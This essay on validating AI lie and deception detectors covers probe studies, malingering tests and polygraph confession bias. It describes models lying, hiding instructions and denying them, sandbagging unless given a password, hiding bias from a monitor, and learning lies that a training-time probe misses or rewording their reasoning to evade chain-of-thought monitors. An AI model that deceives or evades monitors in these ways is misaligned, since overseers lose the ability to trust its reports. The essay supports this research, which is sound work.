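A single detector for all deception makes most sense if different kinds of deception share something inside the model. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested this with probes trained to distinguish honest instructions from deceptive ones. In the training data, the researchers followed both kinds of instruction with the same factual statement as the model's response, and cut it off before the end so that the probe could not rely on whether it was true.

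They trained 2,000 such probes with different instructions, facts, layers and parts of the response. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in accuracy, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, forgery and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten data sets:

| | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.689 |
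| Best single probe, chosen on separate data | 0.721 |
| Best specialised probe for each data set, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The last figure is too high as a forecast, because the researchers picked the best probes after seeing the results. But luck explains only part of the differences between probes. When the researchers split each data set in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also created a data set for each kind of deception. The matching probe was among the top three in eight of 16 cases, compared with about three cases by chance.

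The probes' scores fell into five clusters. Scores for six kinds of deception, including evasion and forgery, had an average correlation of 0.85. Those for another six, including bluffing and concealment, averaged 0.53, and the probe for counterfeiting was in a cluster by itself. This suggests that the probes measure several attributes, though fewer than 16. However, Natarajan and colleagues built every probe by the same method, so some of the correlation may be method variance.

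Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive. That seems too strong, because a probe trained to tell two instructions apart could be detecting what the model was instructed to do. One prompt cast the model as a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation. The model answered truthfully about the 737 MAX, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The researchers themselves suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The standard probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, which is what we would expect if it detected departures from factual recall.

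### Three problems with labelling deception

Smith and colleagues trace the shortage of confidently labelled examples of strategic deception to three problems.

One task is to distinguish strategic deception from reflex. A stick insect deceives predators with its body and an opossum plays dead by instinct, but a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will think. To tell strategy from reflex, researchers must change what the deceiver believes about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes. If a dog whines to be let into the garden, and keeps whining when its owner plainly doesn't believe it, the whining is probably just a learned habit. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably acting by reflex too.

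Other cases are harder to classify. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It might have been hiding its bias from the monitor, or it might have acquired a habit of harsh wording. Without knowing which, we can't tell whether a deception detector should flag the summaries.

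The second problem is role play, as in the earlier example of the secret service agent. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see prompts like those in MASK, Scale AI's honesty benchmark, in real use. The larger and newer models generally rated the prompts as unconvincing. When asked who would write such a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. But the questions themselves may have raised the suspicion.

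Prompts that seem to request a false answer cause a related confusion. In one test, the user says that a correct answer will help to make a biological weapon and demands a single-letter answer. The model Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. Someone trying to deceive the user would be very unlikely to add that explanation.

The third problem is that a prompt can change what a model believes, as when Gemini accepted that it was Qwen. Prompting it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Gemini also nearly always dropped its MASK characters when told that it could stop role-playing. Similar prompts can therefore produce either a sincere mistake or role-play.

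### Workarounds and replies

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and judge each one useful but insufficient.

1. Detect known falsehoods and ignore intent. This removes the need to establish a goal, but researchers must still establish belief, and role play and changed beliefs remain difficult.
2. Take labels from the model's written reasoning. A detector validated this way might recognise only deception that the model spells out.
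3. Train a known belief into a model. Researchers must then check that the training worked, as Cooney and colleagues did, using the same kinds of evidence as for any other belief.
4. Study deception that arises without special training for the experiment. It may be more realistic, but there are more possible explanations for it.
5. Hope that detectors trained on simple lies generalise. They might, but showing that they do requires examples of strategic deception.

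Researchers who remain optimistic mostly favour the first approach. They argue that for many factual statements, experiments can show whether a model believes them, and that it is useful to catch a model saying something it believes is false, whatever its motive. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement the model believes is false.

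The researchers' best evidence of what a model believes comes from its behavior. They trained Claude to obey instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny knowing about them. Claude then obeyed new encrypted instructions, which it could not have done without understanding them, so its denials contradict something it evidently knew.

The evidence is weaker for another of their models, which they trained to do worse at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password. After the model gave each solution, they had it write the user's next message. In these messages, the user objected to 77% of the wrong solutions, but also to 40% of the correct ones. Wang and colleagues concede that the model may believe its wrong answers or may have no stable belief about them.

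Casademunt and colleagues (2026) take the fourth approach with Chinese models trained to censor political topics. Qwen3 often states falsehoods about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answers correctly, which suggests that it has learned the correct answers. These lies are more natural than those of a model organism, though some could still be reflexes. They also don't rule out the human simulator, because an informed person would recognise the same falsehoods.

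In the fifth approach, the detectors that Hopkins and colleagues trained lost most of their advantage on new kinds of lie. The optimists seem right about simple facts, where researchers can vary the circumstances and watch what the model does. Their case is weaker for a model's goals, where the main evidence may be the model's own statements.

### Whether belief and deception are well defined

Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief to the extent that assuming it does helps to predict the system's behaviour. Beliefs, desires and actions are related, so knowing two of them helps to infer the third. If a dog wants food and ignores a cupboard, it probably does not believe there is food inside.

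Researchers trying to make this inference about a language model are often unsure what the model wants as well as what it believes. In plain conversation, the model also does nothing except talk, so if it contradicts itself, there is no separate action to show which statement it believed. Smith and colleagues therefore see promise in studying models that carry out tasks, because the models' actions may contradict their words, as in the cipher experiment.

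Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, argue that a belief or an intention may predict behaviour well without corresponding to any single variable inside the model. Refusal seems to have such a variable, a direction in the activations that reliably triggers it. Deception might instead be like the university in Gilbert Ryle's example, which a visitor to Oxford expects to find as a separate building after seeing the colleges and libraries that make it up. A probe for a single direction could not detect deception of that kind. Angelou and Smith suggest studying the abilities that deception requires, such as modelling what a user believes.

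These doubts are more serious for strategic deception than for lying, because strategic deception requires a goal and a representation of the audience as well as a belief. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* uses a working definition of belief: what the default assistant says consistently when it has no incentive to lie, checked with five answers to each question. This is practical, but a model could also contradict its usual answer without lying, if the prompt changed its belief.

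### A multitrait–multimethod design

A matrix of traits and methods could help to show which attribute a detector tracks. Nobody appears to have built a full one for truth detectors, though *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* comes close for probes. Scale AI argues that many honesty benchmarks really measure accuracy, so human opinion is an obvious trait to set against belief. A reasonable design would measure three traits:

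- whether the model believes its statement is false;
- whether an informed person would call the statement false;
- whether the statement departs from what the prompt asks for.

Evaluators would measure each trait by three methods: an activation probe, follow-up questions to the model, and a judge that reads the written reasoning. To measure human opinion, for example, they could train a probe on people's verdicts, ask the model what most experts would say, and ask the judge the same question.

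The responses must include cases in which the traits come apart:

| Response | Model believes it false | People would call it false | Departs from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies following an encrypted instruction that people cannot read, when asked for the truth | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sincerely repeats a mistake when asked for the truth | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gives a wrong answer as instructed | Yes | Yes | No |
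| Answers correctly despite an instruction to lie | No | No | Yes |

The three traits can combine in eight ways, and if evaluators used equal numbers of each combination, the traits would be uncorrelated. Evaluators could also add role play and fiction as traits, but this would increase the number of combinations.

Two of the traits have good independent measures. Evaluators can poll people about a statement, and they can usually read what the prompt asks for. Suppose a lie probe produced one of these two sets of correlations:

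| Correlation of the lie probe with | Result in its favour | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's score for lying | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| The probe for human opinion | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| The judge's score for human opinion | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| The poll of people | 0.05 | 0.45 |

In the unfavourable set, the lie probe correlates more strongly with measures of human opinion than with another measure of lying. Its 0.45 correlation with the poll would also mean that at least 0.45², or about 20%, of the variance in its scores reflected something other than belief.

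A favourable set would still leave doubt, because the lie probe and the judge could both be measuring a rival attribute that the matrix omits. Evaluators could check for this by changing a model's belief while keeping its words the same. Hollinsworth and colleagues' two model organisms allow such a test, because both denied having the same hidden goal and only one of them had it. A lie detector that scored both denials alike would fail the test, however well it correlated with other detectors.

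Test cases are hardest to find for the combinations in which the model believes something that people would not. Evaluators need separate evidence of the belief, as the cipher provides, and they will rarely have it when a model knows more than they do. A human simulator could therefore pass every test case they managed to verify.

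## Examinees who try to defeat the test

Researchers can assume, usually without saying so, that patients won't change their behaviour to escape most medical tests. Psychologists have had to drop this assumption when they test for feigned illness or lying, because the examinee may gain from a wrong result. The test's sensitivity then depends partly on what examinees know about the test and how much they want to beat it, and both can change after researchers have measured the sensitivity.

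### Tests for feigned memory problems

People who claim compensation for an injury sometimes exaggerate or invent its effects, which psychologists call malingering. Performance validity tests are meant to show whether a claimant is making a full effort on memory tasks. Researchers have usually evaluated these tests in one of two ways. Some ask healthy volunteers to fake an impairment, but cannot be sure that volunteers behave like real claimants. Others use other tests to sort real claimants into malingerers and honest claimants, and must either leave out the ambiguous cases or accept some errors.

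Mossman, Wygant and Gervais avoided both problems in 2012 by fitting a latent class model to the scores. All their tests did better than chance, and the Word Memory Test did best. *Trial 1 versus Trial 2 of the Test of Memory Malingering* (Mossman, Wygant and colleagues, 2017) applied similar methods to 1,198 adults from one outpatient practice. Three-quarters were seeking workers' compensation, and most of the others were involved in lawsuits. All had taken the Test of Memory Malingering (TOMM), the Word Memory Test and the Computerized Assessment of Response Bias, and about 70% had also completed part of the California Verbal Learning Test.

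The model uses graded scores instead of positive and negative results. To get a unique answer, the researchers needed a prior that gave a 99% probability that between 10% and 60% of claimants were feigning. They ran the analysis once on the scores alone and once after classifying some people in advance. They also fitted a separate model for each of the TOMM's two trials, so some entries below are ranges.

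| | AUROC, scores alone | AUROC, some people classified in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Word Memory Test | 0.91–0.92 | 0.92–0.94 |
| TOMM, first trial | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| TOMM, second trial | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Response-bias test | 0.73 | 0.73–0.75 |
| Verbal learning test | 0.72–0.73 | 0.74 |

The estimated share of feigners was between 29% and 32% in all four models. Only 125 people fell below the cut-off in the TOMM's manual. Nearly all of them were probably feigning, but if 30% of the sample was feigning, the cut-off caught about a third of the feigners. Using graded scores from both trials, the researchers could pick out 250 people who were each at least 80% likely to be feigning. They estimated that this group contained about two-thirds of all feigners and only nine honest people.

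The researchers modeled the two TOMM trials separately because the trials' scores are dependent. When they put both trials into one model, the TOMM scores overwhelmed the other tests and the TOMM in effect became the model's standard of truth, as can happen when two tests share many errors. Separating the trials removes the most obvious dependence, but scores on different effort tests tend to be correlated even among people who are doing their best. The AUROCs may therefore be too high, and Mossman and colleagues warn that latent class methods yield upper limits on accuracy.

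The close match between the two columns is only mildly reassuring, because the way the researchers classified people introduced a form of incorporation bias. For the model of the first trial, they classified 146 people as feigning, 125 from their scores on the second trial and 21 from very low scores on other tests in the model. They classified another 35 people as honest for having perfect scores on everything.

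### Feigners whom every test misses

Suppose 300 of 1,000 claimants are feigning, but 60 of the 300 get the same results on the validity tests as honest people do. Three tests each catch 80% of the other 240 feigners, have a specificity of 95%, and err independently. A latent class model would put the 60 in the honest class:

| | True value | Latent class estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share feigning | 30% | 24% |
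| Sensitivity of each test | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Specificity of each test | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The model would fit perfectly, and adding more tests that the 60 can pass would not reveal the error. The hidden class is people who feign on these tests, a smaller group than all people who feign.

Mossman and colleagues acknowledge that some malingerers may have known about the tests and passed them. They doubt that most did, because many claimants scored so low that feigning was the only plausible explanation. Those scores are good evidence that many feigners failed, but they reveal little about how many passed. They also warn that their method can make a reliable test look valid. Counting the letters in a claimant's surname would give the same answer every time, so it could look like an accurate test of malingering.

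Investigators can check the method by using it on groups in which they know who is feigning. *A Bayesian latent group analysis for detecting poor effort* describes two such experiments. The second compared stroke patients with people the researchers had coached to malinger. The latent class method had high sensitivity in both experiments and seemed resistant to coaching, but an experiment may not reproduce the motives of a claimant with a pension at stake.

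### The confession criterion

A polygraph records bodily responses, such as changes in the skin's electrical conductance, while a person answers questions. An examiner then judges whether the person was lying. In a laboratory, experimenters can decide who lies, but the examinees have little to lose. The stakes are much higher for suspects in real investigations, but researchers seldom know for certain who is guilty, so many field studies treat a confession as proof.

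One fault in this criterion, according to an article from the Center for Inquiry (2005), is that some confessions are false. People may confess hoping to soften the consequences of a failed test, and some trust the polygraph so completely that they come to doubt their own memories.

The other fault is selection. Suspects who fail the test are more likely to confess, because police press them harder or they think denial is pointless. Suppose 100 guilty suspects take a polygraph test that detects 70 of them. If 30% of those who fail confess and 10% of those who pass do, the study will include 21 guilty people who failed and three who passed. It will leave out the other 27 who passed, so the polygraph's apparent sensitivity will be 21/24, or 88%, instead of 70%.

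The apparent odds of detection equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two confession rates. In the example, the true odds are 70 to 30 and the ratio is three, so the apparent odds are 210 to 30, or seven to one.

| Confession rate after failing, compared with after passing | Apparent sensitivity if the true figure is 70% | Apparent sensitivity if the true figure is 50% |
|---|---|---|
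| The same | 70% | 50% |
| 3 times as high | 88% | 75% |
| 10 times as high | 96% | 91% |
| Nobody confesses after passing | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, even a coin flip would appear to detect every guilty suspect.

The estimate of specificity can be biased too, depending on how police proceed. Suppose they have two suspects, one of them guilty, and stop testing as soon as one fails. Suppose also that only a guilty suspect who fails confesses, and that the confession clears the other. If the innocent suspect fails first, testing stops, nobody confesses and the case never enters the study. The only innocent people in the sample are those who passed before the guilty suspect failed, so specificity appears to be 100% whatever it really is.

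### The dispute over field studies

The US National Research Council, in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), gives an example like the one above, in which a true sensitivity of 67% appears as 86% and a true sensitivity of 80% appears as 92%. The Council examined 194 studies, of which only 57 met minimal scientific standards and gave usable accuracy figures. It rated the general quality of the research as relatively low, found no field experiments, and concluded that field studies have a potentially serious bias towards overestimating accuracy.

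The National Research Council notes that the main evidence on the polygraph's accuracy came from people who weren't trained to defeat the test. The accuracy figures are therefore a poor guide to how it would perform on a trained spy.

Polygraph researchers have defended the field studies, commonly putting accuracy at about 90%. More recent reviews by supporters argue that laboratory experiments, which do not need confessions, support similar conclusions. But agreement between laboratory and field figures is limited evidence of accuracy in the field. If laboratory studies found 86%, a field study could also report 86% when the true field figure was 67%.

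Krapohl, Shull and Ryan (2002), in *Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimates?*, examined the objection more directly. Using cases from a large US government programme, they compared how well the polygraph detected guilty suspects who confessed and guilty suspects whom investigators caught by other means. The comparison is sensible because the second group did not enter the sample by confessing. But equal detection rates in the two groups would not rule out inflated accuracy estimates. A failed test might have encouraged investigators to keep looking for other evidence, in which case the second group would also contain too few guilty suspects who had passed.

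The best remedy is to establish the truth in the same way for everyone, whatever the test result. The National Research Council suggests that researchers might not act on the results until they have established the truth independently, though it accepts that agencies may consider this unethical. A more modest suggestion is to give examiners the polygraph charts of spies uncovered by other means and of randomly chosen colleagues, and have them score the charts without knowing which are which.

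### Confessions from language models

Cooney and colleagues kept only lies that a model's written reasoning revealed, and this reasoning plays much the same role as a confession. But a suspect may confess because of the polygraph result, whereas the models wrote their reasoning before any detector had scored them, so the filter need not favour a probe.

A closer parallel could arise when a company monitors a model in use. Suppose the model tells 100 lies and a detector flags 60 of them. Reviewers investigate the flagged responses and confirm 50 lies, while complaints from users expose five of the 40 that the detector missed. The company would then know of 55 lies, 50 of which the detector caught, and would calculate a sensitivity of 91% when the true figure is 60%. To avoid this, reviewers would have to investigate a random sample of unflagged responses just as thoroughly.

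### Training a model with a lie detector

Just as a claimant can learn about a test from a lawyer, a language model can adapt to a detector through training. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studied what happens when developers use a detector to help decide which answers a model should learn to give.

The researchers built a data set of about 65,000 conversations, each with one truthful answer and one that contradicts information in the prompt. In one conversation, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. They trained a probe on 5% of the conversations, using the true labels. For the rest, they simulated two kinds of reviewer. An expensive reviewer examines the answers the probe flags and recognises the lies. A cheap reviewer handles the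 others and prefers an undetected lie to the truth. An undetected lie scores 2 points, a truthful answer scores 1 and a detected lie loses 1.

If the probe catches a share t of lies and the model cannot tell which ones, lying earns an average of

2 × (1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t.

This is more than the 1 point for honesty only if t is below one-third. But a model that learned to tell only lies the probe misses would earn 2 points every time, however high t was. So an incentive to deceive remains unless the probe is perfect, and the outcome depends on whether training leads the model to the lies the probe misses.

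Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods. In GRPO, the model writes its own answers and receives scores for them, so it can explore. In DPO, it learns from fixed pairs of answers. Three of the resulting models were:

| Training method | Lies the probe caught before training | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception rose sharply when the probe caught less than about 70% to 75% of lies, and models became overwhelmingly deceptive. With DPO, deception rose gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. Deception also depended on the penalty that developers commonly impose on a model for moving too far from its starting point. When the probe caught about 70% of lies, the GRPO model stayed honest under a strong penalty, but under a weak one about 90% of its answers were lies that the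 probe missed.

Cundy (2025) points out in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* that the probe influenced only the choice of preferred answers and was never part of the reward. Even this indirect influence made the probe's original accuracy figures obsolete.

### Accuracy before and after training

For the first model in the table, almost every answer after training scored below the probe's threshold. An evaluator who relied on the earlier sensitivity of 57% would therefore have greatly overestimated how many lies the probe caught. The probe still had some use, because many of the lies scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms.

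It is harder to tell what happened to the probe's accuracy on the second model. That model's answers had probe scores very similar to those of honest answers, which could mean that the model had become honest or that the probe missed its remaining lies. GPT-4o, which judged whether answers were deceptive, agreed with human labels 91% of the time. If it wrongly called 9% of honest answers deceptive, a completely honest model would appear to lie 9% of the time. The judge's errors could therefore account for the entire 8% deception rate in the table.

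The results also apply to a particular use of the probe, in which Cundy and Gleave scored a trained model's answers by passing them through the original model and reading that model's activations. Training had therefore changed the answers but not the model whose activations the probe read. A probe that read the trained model's own activations might do better or worse. The experiments used one data set and models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the approach would work on much larger ones.

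They recommend using detectors in training only if they catch more than 90% of relevant lies. This seems sensible, but developers would need to know the detection rate, and estimates based on lies that are easy to confirm tend to be too high. With the selection bias in the National Research Council's example, a detector that caught 67% of lies would appear to catch 86%. Developers might think their detector's rate was well outside the range in which GRPO produced deceptive models when it was inside it.

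Cundy and Gleave also recommend keeping a second monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the one used in training. The second monitor is most useful if it does not miss the same cases as the first.

Training can also affect the reference standard. Cundy and Gleave cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat, and found that the reasoning changed to avoid triggering the monitor. OpenAI reported in its September 2026 *Safety overview* that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The evidence came largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. A reference standard built on such reasoning may therefore confirm fewer lies, and those lies may be a less representative sample.
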